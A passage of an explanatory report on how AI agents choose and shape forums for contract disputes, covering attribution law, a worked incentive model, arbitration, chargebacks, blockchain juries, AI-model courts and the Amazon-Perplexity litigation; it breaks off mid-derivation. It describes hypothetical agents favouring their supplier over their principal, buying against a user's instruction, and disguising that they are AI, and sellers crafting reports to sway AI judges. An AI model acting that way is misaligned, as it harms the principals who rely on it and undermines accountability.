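# How AI agents might choose, exploit or build institutions for contracts and disputes

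## Agents, contracts and forums: the basic terms

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that takes actions such as making purchases or signing contracts with little step-by-step human direction. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. A household might tell an AI agent to reorder printer ink whenever the price drops. A manufacturer might let one buy computing time from another company's AI agent, with no human on either side reviewing the terms. Some of these deals will go wrong. If the ink never arrives or the computing job returns unusable results, somebody has to decide who gets the money.

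The forum is whoever or whatever decides a dispute. It can be a court, an arbitrator, a platform's complaints desk, a panel of people who hold a blockchain token, or another AI system. The forum is one part of a contracting institution, which is the set of rules and services that record, judge and enforce agreements. On an online marketplace, the institution consists of the order log, the refund policy, the staff who rule on complaints and the account that holds the buyer's payment, and only the staff are the forum.

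AI agents now accept contract terms, which often name a forum for disputes, so they have begun to influence who judges those disputes. There is little direct evidence yet on how they use this influence. They might favour forums that judge well, look for forums that let their principals cheat, or write their own rules. Any of these could move disputes towards forums that are only weakly accountable to people.

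Much of the subject concerns arbitration, which is private judging that the parties agree to and that courts will usually enforce. According to the treaty database LegaCarta's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*, the New York Convention of 1958 requires the courts of member states to give effect to agreements to arbitrate and to enforce awards made in other countries, with limited exceptions. The online list *Contracting States* includes 172 parties to the convention, so the winner of an award in one country can usually collect in most others.

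Parties normally use two short clauses: a forum clause, which names the forum, and a governing-law clause, which names the law that the forum must apply. The law need not be that of the place where the forum sits, so an arbitrator in Singapore can decide a case under English law. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a standard through which AI agents can now find both clauses in machine-readable form.

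### When the choice happens, and who makes it

When two parties agree on a forum at signing, they do not yet know which of them will have a complaint, so each has some reason to want a forum that finds the truth cheaply. Once a delivery has failed, that reason is gone. The buyer wants the forum most likely to order a refund, and the seller wants the one least likely to. If the law leaves several forums open at that stage, the side that files can choose the one most likely to rule for it, which lawyers call forum shopping.

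Choosing a forum before a dispute arises does not guarantee neutrality, though. A seller that takes payment first and makes the same sale many times knows it will nearly always be the one answering complaints, so it has reason to choose a forum that favors defendants.

It also matters who chooses the forum. A choice is joint if both parties make it knowing what the forum does, and one-sided if only one party makes it or understands it. Many forum clauses in consumer terms are therefore one-sided, even though both sides accept them, because the buyer doesn't know what the named forum does. AI agents could make one-sided choices more or less common. An agent can read forty pages of terms in seconds and check the forum's record, if the forum publishes one, which few human shoppers have done. But it can also accept whatever terms it is given, and do so faster than a human could.

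Human accountability means that an identified person can learn of a ruling, can contest it, and has to answer for the conduct behind it. A forum can fail to meet any of these requirements. For example, the losing side cannot contest a ruling if a program moves the money within seconds and allows no appeal. If a panel rules against an AI agent whose owner nobody can find, no person answers for what the agent did.

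### Why a click by software binds a person

The law mostly treats an AI agent as an instrument, and whoever uses the instrument owns the result.

In the United States, the main state law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that states adopt individually. Under West Virginia's version, in the *Automated transaction* section of its code, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. A human can also form a contract by dealing with an electronic agent.

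Congress passed a federal counterpart, E-SIGN, in 2000. In the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title, E-SIGN defines an electronic agent as a program used independently to start an action or respond to a record without an individual's review at the time, which easily covers modern AI. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (2010), nobody may deny effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN therefore removes only the objection that a machine was involved, and other law has to determine whether the machine's action is attributable to that person.

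The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts laws for states to copy, provides the most explicit rule for attributing an automated system's actions to a person. The rule is Article 7 of its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). If the parties agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure governs. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. Where several people could fit that description, the guide lists factors to consider, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected outcome is not by itself a ground for denying attribution.

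Article 8 partly protects the principal. The other side may not rely on an action that the principal could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew, or should have known, that the principal did not expect it. This exception would seem to clearly cover a seller who hides a bizarre forum clause in text written to steer software into accepting it. But the parties can agree to drop article 8, and a platform's standard rules might include such an agreement.

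A model law binds nobody until a state enacts it, and the UN General Assembly has only recommended this one. UNCITRAL's country-by-country overview of 1 September (UNCITRAL, 2026) covers eleven model laws but does not yet include it, so the overview doesn't show whether any state has enacted it. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting clauses that build on the model law, for firms to put in their own contracts. The European Law Institute has not yet approved the draft.

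Agency law, the older body of rules on people who act for others, reaches much the same result, as a recent case shows. Sandra Maggi had never bought a plane ticket, so her friend Kathy Martin booked for her through an online travel agency. Martin ticked the boxes accepting the terms, which sent every dispute to arbitration, barred class actions and specified California law. When Maggi's husband needed heart surgery and the couple stayed at home, the agency refunded his ticket but not hers, and she sued in the federal court in Delaware. She argued that she had never seen the terms and had asked Martin to buy tickets and insurance, not to give up her right to go to court.

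In *Maggi v. International Travel Network, LLC*, Bibas (2026) sent Maggi to arbitration anyway. He held that Martin had actual authority because she reasonably took the instruction to buy as permission to accept the terms that came with the purchase. Martin also had apparent authority, because Maggi was there for much of the call giving directions and the travel agency could reasonably believe that Martin spoke for her. Maggi's claim that the clause was unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, also failed, partly because the terms let customers opt out by email within 30 days and she never did.

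That case is a single trial court's ruling, and everyone in it is human. Apparent authority applies fairly easily to software, because it depends on what the travel agency believed. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and it is unclear how that test applies to a program. The scope of the agent's job also matters. Bibas distinguished an earlier case in which a plant's production manager had signed a delivery receipt containing an arbitration clause, because signing contracts was not ordinarily part of that manager's work. By the same logic, a firm might escape a forum clause that its AI agent accepted while only confirming deliveries.

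Agency law disciplines human agents by making them pay, as Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law*. In their example, an agent with authority to spend $100 who spends $150 may owe the extra $50. No court can collect $50 from a program, so the loss falls on either the principal, the program's supplier or the other party. Riedl and Desai also worry about loyalty. An AI agent might buy an item for $450 when it was on sale elsewhere for $425, because the agent's supplier has a deal with the more expensive seller, and the user may never learn of the lower price. An AI agent might also accept the forum that suits its supplier, and the user is even less likely to notice that than the difference in price.

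The attribution rule also leaves some ordinary contract questions open. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, lists them from a practising lawyer's point of view: which of several layers of terms governs, which act counted as acceptance, when it happened, and how much discretion the principal had left to the software. He also thinks the unconscionability argument gets stronger when an AI agent does the buying, because the usual reply to a customer who complains about standard terms is that she could have read them, and a user who was never on the checkout page could not have. Patel still expects courts to be reluctant to throw out standard terms. A user whose AI agent buys something three weeks after the instruction has a better case than Maggi, who lost but was at least present for the transaction.

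Attributing an agent's actions to a person usually makes that person accountable for the deal, but it doesn't ensure that they know the contract contains a forum clause. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act expressly allows contracts that no human has looked at, so a principal can be bound by a forum clause without knowing the forum exists.

### A worked example

Suppose a buyer's AI agent hires a seller's AI agent to clean up a database for $400. The work costs the seller $300. The buyer puts the $400 in escrow, where a third party or a program holds it until a condition is met. If the seller delivers nothing, the buyer complains, and the forum orders a refund with probability *d*. Otherwise the seller gets the money.

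Two assumptions keep the sums simple: the buyer disputes every failure, and the forum never refunds honest work. A seller who performs then earns 400 − 300 = $100. A seller who does nothing collects $400 whenever the forum gets it wrong, which averages 400(1 − *d*). Performing is at least as good as cheating when

100 ≥ 400(1 − *d*), that is, when *d* ≥ 0.75.

The threshold is the cost divided by the price, so work with a thinner margin needs a better forum. If the job cost $360, *d* would have to reach 0.90.

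In this example, the parties can choose among three forums. The finished job is worth $500 to the buyer, so honest trade creates $200 for the two of them to share. The forum they choose charges its fee on every job, disputed or not, so the fee doesn't affect whether the seller performs.

| Forum | *d* | Fee | Cheating pays | Performing pays | Seller's best move | Joint gain after fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
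| Human arbitrator | 0.95 | $150 | $20 | $100 | Perform | $50 |
| Automated panel | 0.80 | $5 | $80 | $100 | Perform | $195 |
| Seller-friendly panel | 0.10 | $5 | $360 | $100 | Cheat | −$5 |

Two informed parties pick the automated panel. It makes four times as many mistakes as the human arbitrator, and they are still right to pick it, because it is already accurate enough to keep the seller honest and the extra accuracy costs $145. (Many real forums charge only when somebody files a case. In this tidy world honest sellers would then never trigger a fee, and the human arbitrator and the automated panel would tie.)

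A seller facing a buyer who knows nothing about forums will write the seller-friendly panel into the terms. It charges the same $5 as the automated panel but leaves the seller with $360 on average instead of $100, nearly all of it at the buyer's expense. A buyer who knew that the panel's *d* was 0.10 would walk away. The panel earns $5 each time a seller names it, so it has a reason to keep *d* low. Shaping rules or rulings to attract those who pick the forum is called forum selling.

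Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the automated panel's win, however. If the buyer lets one failure in ten pass without complaint, the seller's chance of having to refund drops to 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, just under the threshold, and cheating becomes profitable. With the human arbitrator it drops only to 0.855. Wrongful refunds also weaken the incentive to do honest work. If the forum refunds honest work with probability *e*, the condition becomes *d* − *e* ≥ 0.75, so the automated panel can wrong at most 5 honest sellers in 100 and the human arbitrator at most 20. Whether the cheap forum is good enough therefore depends on error rates that have to be measured.

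At a hundredth of the scale, the job costs the seller $3, sells for $4 and is worth $5 to the buyer. The seller still needs *d* of at least 0.75, but the parties have only $2 to share, so it makes no sense to pay $150, or even $5, for a forum. They would use a panel with *d* = 0.80 that charged two cents, since it would leave them $1.98, but no person can read a complaint for that fee. For purchases this small, which AI agents could make in enormous numbers, the realistic choice is between an automated forum and none. Without a forum, *d* is zero, and a seller with no reputation to protect will take the money without doing the job.

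These sums count only the buyer's and seller's gains and losses. Suppose the database holds stolen addresses, and cleaning it up leads to $300 of fraud against the people listed in it. The joint gain in the table is still $195, but there is a net loss of $105 once the fraud is included. Both parties still pick the automated panel. The seller delivers, the buyer is satisfied and neither files a complaint, so the people on the list never come before any forum.

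## The forums an AI agent can use in 2026 and who picks them

The forums in that example were imaginary, but an AI agent choosing one in late 2026 can find several kinds of real ones. Some are old, like arbitration and the card chargeback. Others run on blockchains, and a few exist only as drafts or announcements. Most of the evidence on the newer ones comes from specifications, operators' own descriptions and court papers, which show how people designed the forums but very little about how deployed agents use them.

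### How an agent finds the terms

The Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the legal-technology company Integra Ledger launched in June 2026, gives agents a fixed place to look for a seller's terms. A seller that adopts it puts a small file on its web server, at an address that is the same on every site, and any agent that knows the convention can fetch it. Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only one entry in the file, a link to a downloadable copy of the seller's terms. Information about disputes is optional, so a seller can comply fully while naming the forum only deep inside a long PDF of its terms.

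A seller can also add a dispute-resolution entry. In a pre-launch version of the Legal Context Protocol specification, *Level 4*, which is advisory, gives this entry six fields. Three are human-readable summaries of the method, the jurisdiction and the contact for filing a dispute. The other three are a fingerprint of the dispute clause, a link to its text, and a link to a catalogue of services from the organisation that would hear the case. A jurisdiction field of "New York, USA" could mean New York law or a hearing in New York, so a careful agent still has to read the clause.

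The fingerprint is a SHA-256 hash, a string of characters that a standard calculation derives from a document. Changing even one comma in the document produces a different string. An agent can fetch the clause, run the calculation and check that the result matches the fingerprint. If a seller added a sentence to an arbitration body's standard clause making the buyer pay all the fees, the altered clause's hash would not match.

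A second fingerprint, of the whole terms document, ties the terms to the payment. As the American Arbitration Association describes the process, the agent retrieves the terms for a transaction and checks them against the fingerprint that the seller quoted. If the agent goes ahead, the payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps its own copy of the terms. In a later dispute, either side can recalculate the fingerprint from its copy and show which terms applied. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the fingerprint, so if a buyer's agent deletes the terms after checkout, the buyer's payment record shows that some document governed the sale but not what it said.

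The catalogue comes closest to letting an agent choose. An agent can browse a provider's services, options and limits, then generate a clause to suit the deal. A buyer's agent might offer the seller a clause for a single arbitrator who decides from documents alone. But the seller has to agree, and the protocol doesn't require anyone to negotiate.

The protocol also does not decide disputes, tell parties what terms to use or stop a bad deal from going through. The association says the protocol makes an agreement easier to prove but does not make it enforceable. None of the six dispute fields reports how often the forum catches a failure to deliver (the *d* of the worked example), so an agent that relies on the file alone knows who will judge a dispute but not how well they judge.

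An arbitration provider that helps write the standard by which agents find arbitration providers has an obvious conflict of interest. AAA's *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes* states that the association has no seat on the committee that governs the protocol, and that the protocol requires no particular dispute process. The page lists nineteen participating organisations, including Google, IBM and Circle. Neither the page nor the launch statement reports how many sites publish the file or how many agents read it. The launch statement does include a Gartner projection that AI agents will handle 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028, but this doesn't measure the protocol's use.

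### An arbitrator with an AI assistant

The association also offers a service it calls the AI Arbitrator. The software analyses both sides' submissions and identifies the main issues, but a human arbitrator decides the case and issues the final award. The service is open to eligible two-party commercial disputes that can be decided on documents alone. It would cover the $400 database job if both sides were firms, but not a household's missing printer ink.

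The forum gets its authority from the contract. One side starts a case by filing a demand with a copy of the arbitration clause and paying a fee. The association's sample clause provides that a court may enter judgment on the award, which lets court officers collect on a private ruling. In the United States, a judge will set an award aside only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding the powers given by the contract, and usually not because the arbitrator misread the evidence.

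Human accountability is fairly strong here because a named person signs the award, both sides receive it, and a court can enforce it. It is weaker if the arbitrator only reads the AI analysis and signs than if they read the whole file and use the analysis as a checklist. In its description, AAA does not specify how much of the file the arbitrator must review, what the service costs, or how many cases have been decided.

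### Chargebacks and platform desks

The most familiar forum for ordinary shopping is the card chargeback process, which the contract between buyer and seller doesn't have to name. A buyer who paid by card complains to the bank that issued it. That bank can reverse the charge, and the seller can respond through its own bank with evidence such as a delivery record. If neither bank concedes, the card network decides, and the losing side usually pays a fee, though the buyer normally pays nothing.

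In the United States, federal law gives credit-card holders the right to dispute billing errors with their bank, so a seller cannot remove that right with a forum clause. A buyer who pays in a digital currency usually has no equivalent right. An AI agent that switches from a card to a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to a currency such as the dollar) to save on fees therefore also changes the forum for any dispute, probably without anyone thinking of the switch as a legal decision.

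Chargebacks can be hard to decide when an agent made the purchase, because no single company holds all the evidence of whether the user authorised it. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the AI provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of a charge. All three records may be accurate. The retailer received a valid access token, perhaps one that the user approved weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never left the AI provider's system.

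Luitel's remedy is a signed record linking the user, the agent and the limits of the task, which both the retailer and the payment service can check. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents acting for users to keep real-time records of what they do. Fortune reports that the bill would not expressly require records that connect across all the companies involved.

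On a marketplace, the platform can rule on disputes. The buyer opens a case, staff or software look at the messages and tracking data, and the platform refunds the buyer or pays the seller from money it already controls. The platform's terms create this process, and any appeal usually goes to the same company. The platform's commission typically covers the cost. The platform can enforce its ruling itself by adjusting a balance or closing an account. It also chooses how much to tell the parties about its reasons.

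Stone (2026) says in *ADRP*, an internet draft on agent disputes, that Upwork, Stripe Connect and eBay can resolve 60% to 95% of disputes automatically. These figures are rough, come from someone designing a competing system, and cover platforms that mostly serve people. They still suggest that automated dispute resolution was routine before AI agents started shopping.

### Escrow with an evaluator

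Escrow can make the ruling and the payment a single step. The buyer's agent locks $400 in a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds or moves assets by fixed rules. The seller's agent does the work. An evaluator then approves or rejects it, and the program pays the seller or refunds the buyer accordingly. The evaluator can be a person, an AI model or a simple test script.

The deal names the evaluator, so the side that drafts the deal has the most influence over the choice. If the buyer controls the evaluator, the buyer can take good work and reject it to get the money back, which raises *e*, the rate of wrongful refunds. If the seller controls it, *d* falls. A neutral evaluator fixes both problems only if it can tell good work from bad. For the database job, a script can count duplicate entries cheaply and perfectly, but it can't tell whether the seller merged the records of two different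 people named John Smith.

There is no appeal unless the contract includes one. On a public blockchain, anyone can see that the money moved, but the record may contain only the evaluator's yes or no. A wronged party could still sue if it can identify the other side.

The Legal Context Protocol recommends escrow for high-value deals, where it is worth tying up the money. For large numbers of tiny purchases, it suggests checking delivery before or around the time of payment, because a later dispute would cost more than the purchase, as with the $4 job.

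### Courts of token holders

An evaluator is a single point of failure. Kleros, a dispute service on the Ethereum blockchain, tries to avoid this by using a jury. The parties name Kleros as the arbitrator in their smart contract. Prospective jurors lock up tokens as a stake, and when a dispute arises, the system draws a few of them at random, with better odds for those who staked more. The jurors look at the evidence and vote, and the smart contract distributes the money according to the majority's decision. The losing side can appeal by paying for a larger jury, and the fees rise with each round.

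Kleros's jurors are strangers with no professional reputation to lose, so Kleros has to give them a reason to be careful. It rewards those who vote with the majority and takes some of the stake put up by those who don't.

Suppose, with made-up amounts, that a juror gains $10 for voting with the majority and loses $20 for voting against it. After reading the file, she thinks the seller did the work, but she believes there is a 70% chance that the majority will order a refund. Her expected payoff is 0.7 × $10 − 0.3 × $20 = $1 if she votes for the refund and 0.3 × $10 − 0.7 × $20 = −$11 if she votes for the seller, so she votes for the refund even though she thinks the seller should win.

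If *p* is her estimate of the chance that the majority will order a refund, voting for it pays 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) and voting against it pays 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*. Voting for the refund pays more whenever *p* is above one half. Changing the dollar amounts doesn't change that threshold, because the payoff depends only on matching the other jurors. Her own view of the case matters only as evidence of what they will think.

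The designers rely on truth as a focal point, the answer people converge on when they want to agree but can't talk to each other. If the tracking number shows that the parcel arrived, every juror expects the others to notice, so honest voting pays. This approach works less well when the facts are unclear or when jurors share another expectation, such as that buyers usually win. With these amounts, a juror must match the majority two times in three to break even, so a thoughtful juror might avoid hard cases.

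Hard cases seem to be common. Citing Kleros data, Stone reports that about 40% of decentralised arbitration cases turn on an ambiguous specification rather than on whether something happened. The figure doesn't show how many cases involved AI agents. The votes are on a public blockchain, but jurors can use pseudonyms, so a losing party can see how the jury voted without learning who was on it. Some token-holder rulings have been fiercely contested, and they matter most for the question, discussed later, of whether human courts can still intervene.

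### Courts of AI models

GenLayer, another blockchain project, replaces the jurors with software. Its contracts can include instructions in ordinary language, such as "release payment if the report covers all five suppliers". Validators, the computers that process transactions on the network, each run an AI model. One validator proposes a result, and the others use their own models to decide whether to accept it. The majority decides, and a party who disagrees can pay for an appeal that brings in more validators. The contract then carries out the result, normally without human involvement.

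The case for using several models depends on their making different mistakes. If five validators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right about 94% of the time. That would take the forum from useless to good enough in the thin-margin version of the database job, where the seller's costs were $360 and *d* had to reach 0.90. But if all five run the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and the four extra validators add only expense. Appeals have the same limitation, because twenty copies of a model can repeat an error as easily as five.

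A seller might also write its delivery report to persuade a model, which is a different skill from doing the work. Human jurors can fall for this too, but a seller can privately test a trick on a widely used model, then reuse it thousands of times if it works.

Circle, the company behind the USDC stablecoin, is planning a mixture of these designs for its Arc blockchain. According to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026), chief executive Jeremy Allaire described a system in which AI jurors or arbitrators would work alongside human arbitrators to review contested work before a decision on payment. He also mentioned staking. As of 20 October 2026, Allaire had not presented the system as already available, so there is no usage to report. It is also too early to say how accountable it would be, because the article gives no fees, appeal rules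 or method for choosing the human arbitrators.

### Two drafts for agent disputes

Two proposals would give agents a common language for disputes, regardless of who decides them. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and publication does not mean the Task Force has adopted it. Each proposal comes from someone at a company that wants to provide the service.

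*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (ADP; Kotecha, 2025) lets an agent file a claim directly with a dispute service. The service notifies the other side's agent, collects evidence, and sends the case to a panel of humans, AI systems or both. If the other side doesn't answer, the service may rule against it by default. Awards come in two formats, one for software to act on and a PDF for people to read. Each step goes into a log in which every entry contains the fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can alter an earlier entry without detection. This version expired on 17 April 2026.

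The draft includes a sample directory of arbitrators, one of which is a GPT-4 system with 15,420 completed cases and a fairness score of 0.91. These figures are made-up placeholders that illustrate the format. The Legal Context Protocol's dispute fields lack information such as a published error or bias audit. An agent comparing forums would need that information and some reason to trust the auditor.

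ADRP, the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, is newer and more restrictive. Only principals can file disputes. An agent that spots a problem may send its principal a warning. If the principal does nothing, the warning lapses after 72 hours for smaller transactions and 14 days for larger ones. Before the agent starts work, the principal signs a document that fixes the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. When a dispute arises, a verifiable random draw picks the panel from that pool, so neither side can then choose a friendly arbitrator.

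Disputes over whether work was good enough go to an AI panel for transactions of up to $1,000 and to human arbitrators for larger ones. The filing fee is 10% of the transaction's value, with a minimum of $1 for the AI panel and $50 for the humans, and a filer who wins gets the fee back. A party can appeal to a larger panel within 12 hours of an AI ruling or 48 hours of a human one. Escrow holds the money in the meantime, and the seller gets paid if the buyer stays silent after delivery.

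For the $400 database job, the buyer would pay $40 to file, which is reasonable if the seller delivered nothing. For the $4 job, the minimum fee is a quarter of the price, but a bigger obstacle is that a person has to decide to file, and few people would spend even a minute on that. The principal can appoint a delegate, such as a compliance team, but its time costs money too. In the earlier example, the automated panel stopped deterring cheats once the buyer ignored one failure in ten. Keeping people in charge of disputes therefore has a real drawback, because requiring human attention for every complaint could easily push the number of ignored failures far higher.

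ADRP's first version covers only business deals within the United States, and Stone leaves out juries of token holders until lawyers have reviewed them. The draft also contradicts itself. If arbitrators miss their deadline, a table gives the buyer a refund, but the text recommends holding the money and appointing a new panel. The draft is a work in progress, valid until 8 March 2027, and reports no decided cases.

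### The forums compared

| Forum | Who names it | Who decides | Cost of complaining | Appeal | How the ruling takes effect | What a human can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA with AI Arbitrator | The contract | A human, with AI analysis | Filing and arbitration fees | Narrow court review | Payment, or a court judgment | The parties see a signed award |
| Card chargeback | Comes with the card | Banks, then the card network | Usually free for the buyer | Limited review by the network | Banks reverse the charge | The result, often few reasons |
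| Platform desk | The platform's terms | Staff or software | Usually none | Usually to the same platform | The platform adjusts balances | Whatever the platform discloses |
| Evaluator escrow | The job contract | A person, AI model or script | Varies | None unless the contract adds one | A program releases the money | The transfer, perhaps no reasons |
| Kleros | The smart contract | Randomly drawn token holders | Jurors' fees | A larger jury at a higher fee | The smart contract pays | Votes, but often not jurors' names |
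| GenLayer | The smart contract | Several AI models | Network fees | More validators | The smart contract pays | The result and the validators' votes |
| ADP (expired draft) | The parties' agreement | Humans, AI or both | Set by the service | Set by the chosen rules | Voluntary payment or a program | A PDF award and a linked log |
| ADRP (draft) | A document the principal signs | AI up to $1,000, humans above | 10% of value, minimum $1 or $50 | A larger panel, within hours or days | Escrow pays out | Signed rulings in a permanent log |

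### Who picks

An AI agent usually chooses a product and accepts the forum that comes with it, so it has less say than the variety of forums suggests. It can still refuse a seller whose terms name a bad forum, pick a payment method that comes with chargebacks, or propose a clause from a catalogue. Refusing gives the agent real influence when it can easily buy elsewhere, such as when ten sellers offer the same printer ink.

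The principal can narrow the choice in advance, for example by telling the agent to pay only by card. ADRP formalises this in a document that the principal signs. But in the draft's first version, the arbitrators come from a list that SwarmSync, Stone's company, compiles. Every such document points to that list, so a principal who signs agrees to SwarmSync's selection.

Sellers have an advantage because they write the terms first. The Legal Context Protocol makes those terms easier to find and harder to change secretly, but the seller still writes the file that contains them. If an agent accepts whatever is in the file, the protocol mainly provides better proof of a choice the seller made alone.

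All of this assumes that the agent can access the shop. Amazon has spent the past year trying to keep some agents out. In 2025 Perplexity, an AI company, released Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon from a user's account. Amazon had already told the company that its AI products were not welcome. The assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent, which made it harder to block. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California laws against computer intrusion.

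Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon an injunction on 9 March 2026. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had collected. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026), writing for the court, held that the user was accessing Amazon with the assistant as a tool, which fits the contract law described earlier. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading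 could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. He limited the ruling to the evidence in the case and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

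A footnote in the August opinion may matter more for the choice of forum than the ruling itself. In it, Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, accusing it of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Constantin noted that both moves relied on contract law rather than hacking law. The Perplexity case was still open then.

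Amazon has reasons for blocking Meta's Muse assistant besides keeping customers to itself. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. An agent that hides what it is also makes disputes harder to settle, because the records won't show who or what placed the order.

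The law firm FBT Gibbons argues that platform terms like these work as private regulation. The platform writes them alone, can usually change them when it chooses, and enforces them by cutting off access. A merchant that depends on Amazon may not be able to leave without serious losses, even though the law tends to treat businesses as able to look after themselves. The layers of terms can also conflict. For example, a customer's contract with an AI provider may permit automated buying while the merchant's terms allow only human buyers.

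Defenders of the platforms reply that a company is entitled to design its own product and decide whom to deal with. This argument is stronger when applied to shoppers, who can often buy the same shirt elsewhere, than to merchants who get most of their sales from one site. The European Union requires platforms to give merchants at least 15 days' notice of changed terms, state reasons for suspensions and provide an internal complaints process. According to FBT Gibbons, the United States has nothing comparable.

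Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* offers a possible compromise, proposing that the user's delegation should determine whom an agent acts for and the platform's permission should determine where it may act. He wants agents to carry credentials that work across sites, so that a platform could identify an agent without running the only registry. That would answer Amazon's complaint about disguised agents, but a platform could still refuse entry to a properly identified agent, or admit it only on condition that it use the platform's own complaints desk.

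For now, a platform can block an agent even when the law on computer intrusion favors the agent. A customer who objects has a dispute with the platform itself, and the forum clause in the platform's terms is the starting point for deciding who hears it.

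## The case that free choice selects good forums

A customer who dislikes a platform's forum clause can sometimes shop elsewhere, and the most optimistic view of AI agents and forums relies on that. In the earlier database example, a buyer who knew that the seller's panel almost never ordered refunds would refuse the deal. The seller could offer a discount to keep the buyer, but the discount would have to exceed the seller's gain from friendly rulings, because a seller who takes the money and skips the work also destroys the value of the trade. So the seller does better by naming a forum that buyers trust, and the friendly panel loses its fees.

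The argument usually fails for human shoppers, because most purchases aren't worth the time it takes to read a forum clause, so sellers lose no business by including a bad one. AI agents could change that by reading the clauses for them.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. An agent can read every review and compare every option, where a person samples a few. As agents steer demand towards better offers, producers get clearer signals about what buyers want and have more reason to supply it. They think the case for agents is strongest in markets where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't fit how they use their phones. They don't apply this to courts or arbitrators, but agreeing to a forum clause without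 reading it is the same kind of mistake.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, also expect agents to reduce friction in markets, but they note that an agent's choices may not match its principal's wishes. In a large market, these errors do little harm to prices if they are independent and average out. They do more harm if agents are systematically biased towards certain marketplaces or are manipulated. Forums would have the same problem. If millions of agents run on a few models, a forum that learns how to look good to those models could win a lot of business without judging well. Shahidi and colleagues give a precedent. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops, but sellers responded by making their prices harder to compare.

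### A judge who cannot seize anything

Competition between private forums is useful only if a private forum can make the loser pay. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how a judge with no police could do this. The model is based on the fairs of medieval Champagne, where a merchant could sell bad cloth and never come back.

In the model, two strangers meet to trade, and each can be honest or cheat. If both are honest, each earns 1. If both cheat, each earns 0, the same as not trading. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner gets −β, a loss big enough that the two together earn less than if both were honest. In a single trade, cheating earns more whatever the other merchant does. Trading repeatedly doesn't help if every partner is new and knows nothing about the past, so everyone cheats.

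If merchants knew how everyone else had behaved, they could refuse to deal with cheats, and no judge would be necessary. But in a large community that knowledge is expensive. The judge supplies just enough of it, in six steps:

1. Before trading, each merchant can pay *Q* to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid awards.
2. They trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A victim can appeal at a cost of *C*, but only if he made the query in step 1.
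4. The judge, who never makes a mistake, awards *J* to an honest merchant whose partner cheated.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs him *f*(*J*), which is at least *J* and may be more if he has to sell land to raise the money.
6. The judge permanently records any unpaid award.

Merchants with clean records always make the query, and they deal honestly only with others who have made it and have clean records. Anyone who is cheated appeals, and the cheat pays. If three conditions hold, this is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it while the others stick to it.

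Cheating and then paying the award must be no better than honesty, so *f*(*J*) has to be at least α − 1. Appealing must be worth the trouble, so *J* has to be at least *C*. And a cheat must prefer paying to losing all future trade. An honest trade is worth 1 − *Q* after the query fee. Let δ be the value today of a dollar from the next trade, which is near 1 for someone who trades constantly and near 0 for someone who hardly trades at all. All future trade is then worth (1 − *Q*)δ/(1 − δ), and the three conditions combine into

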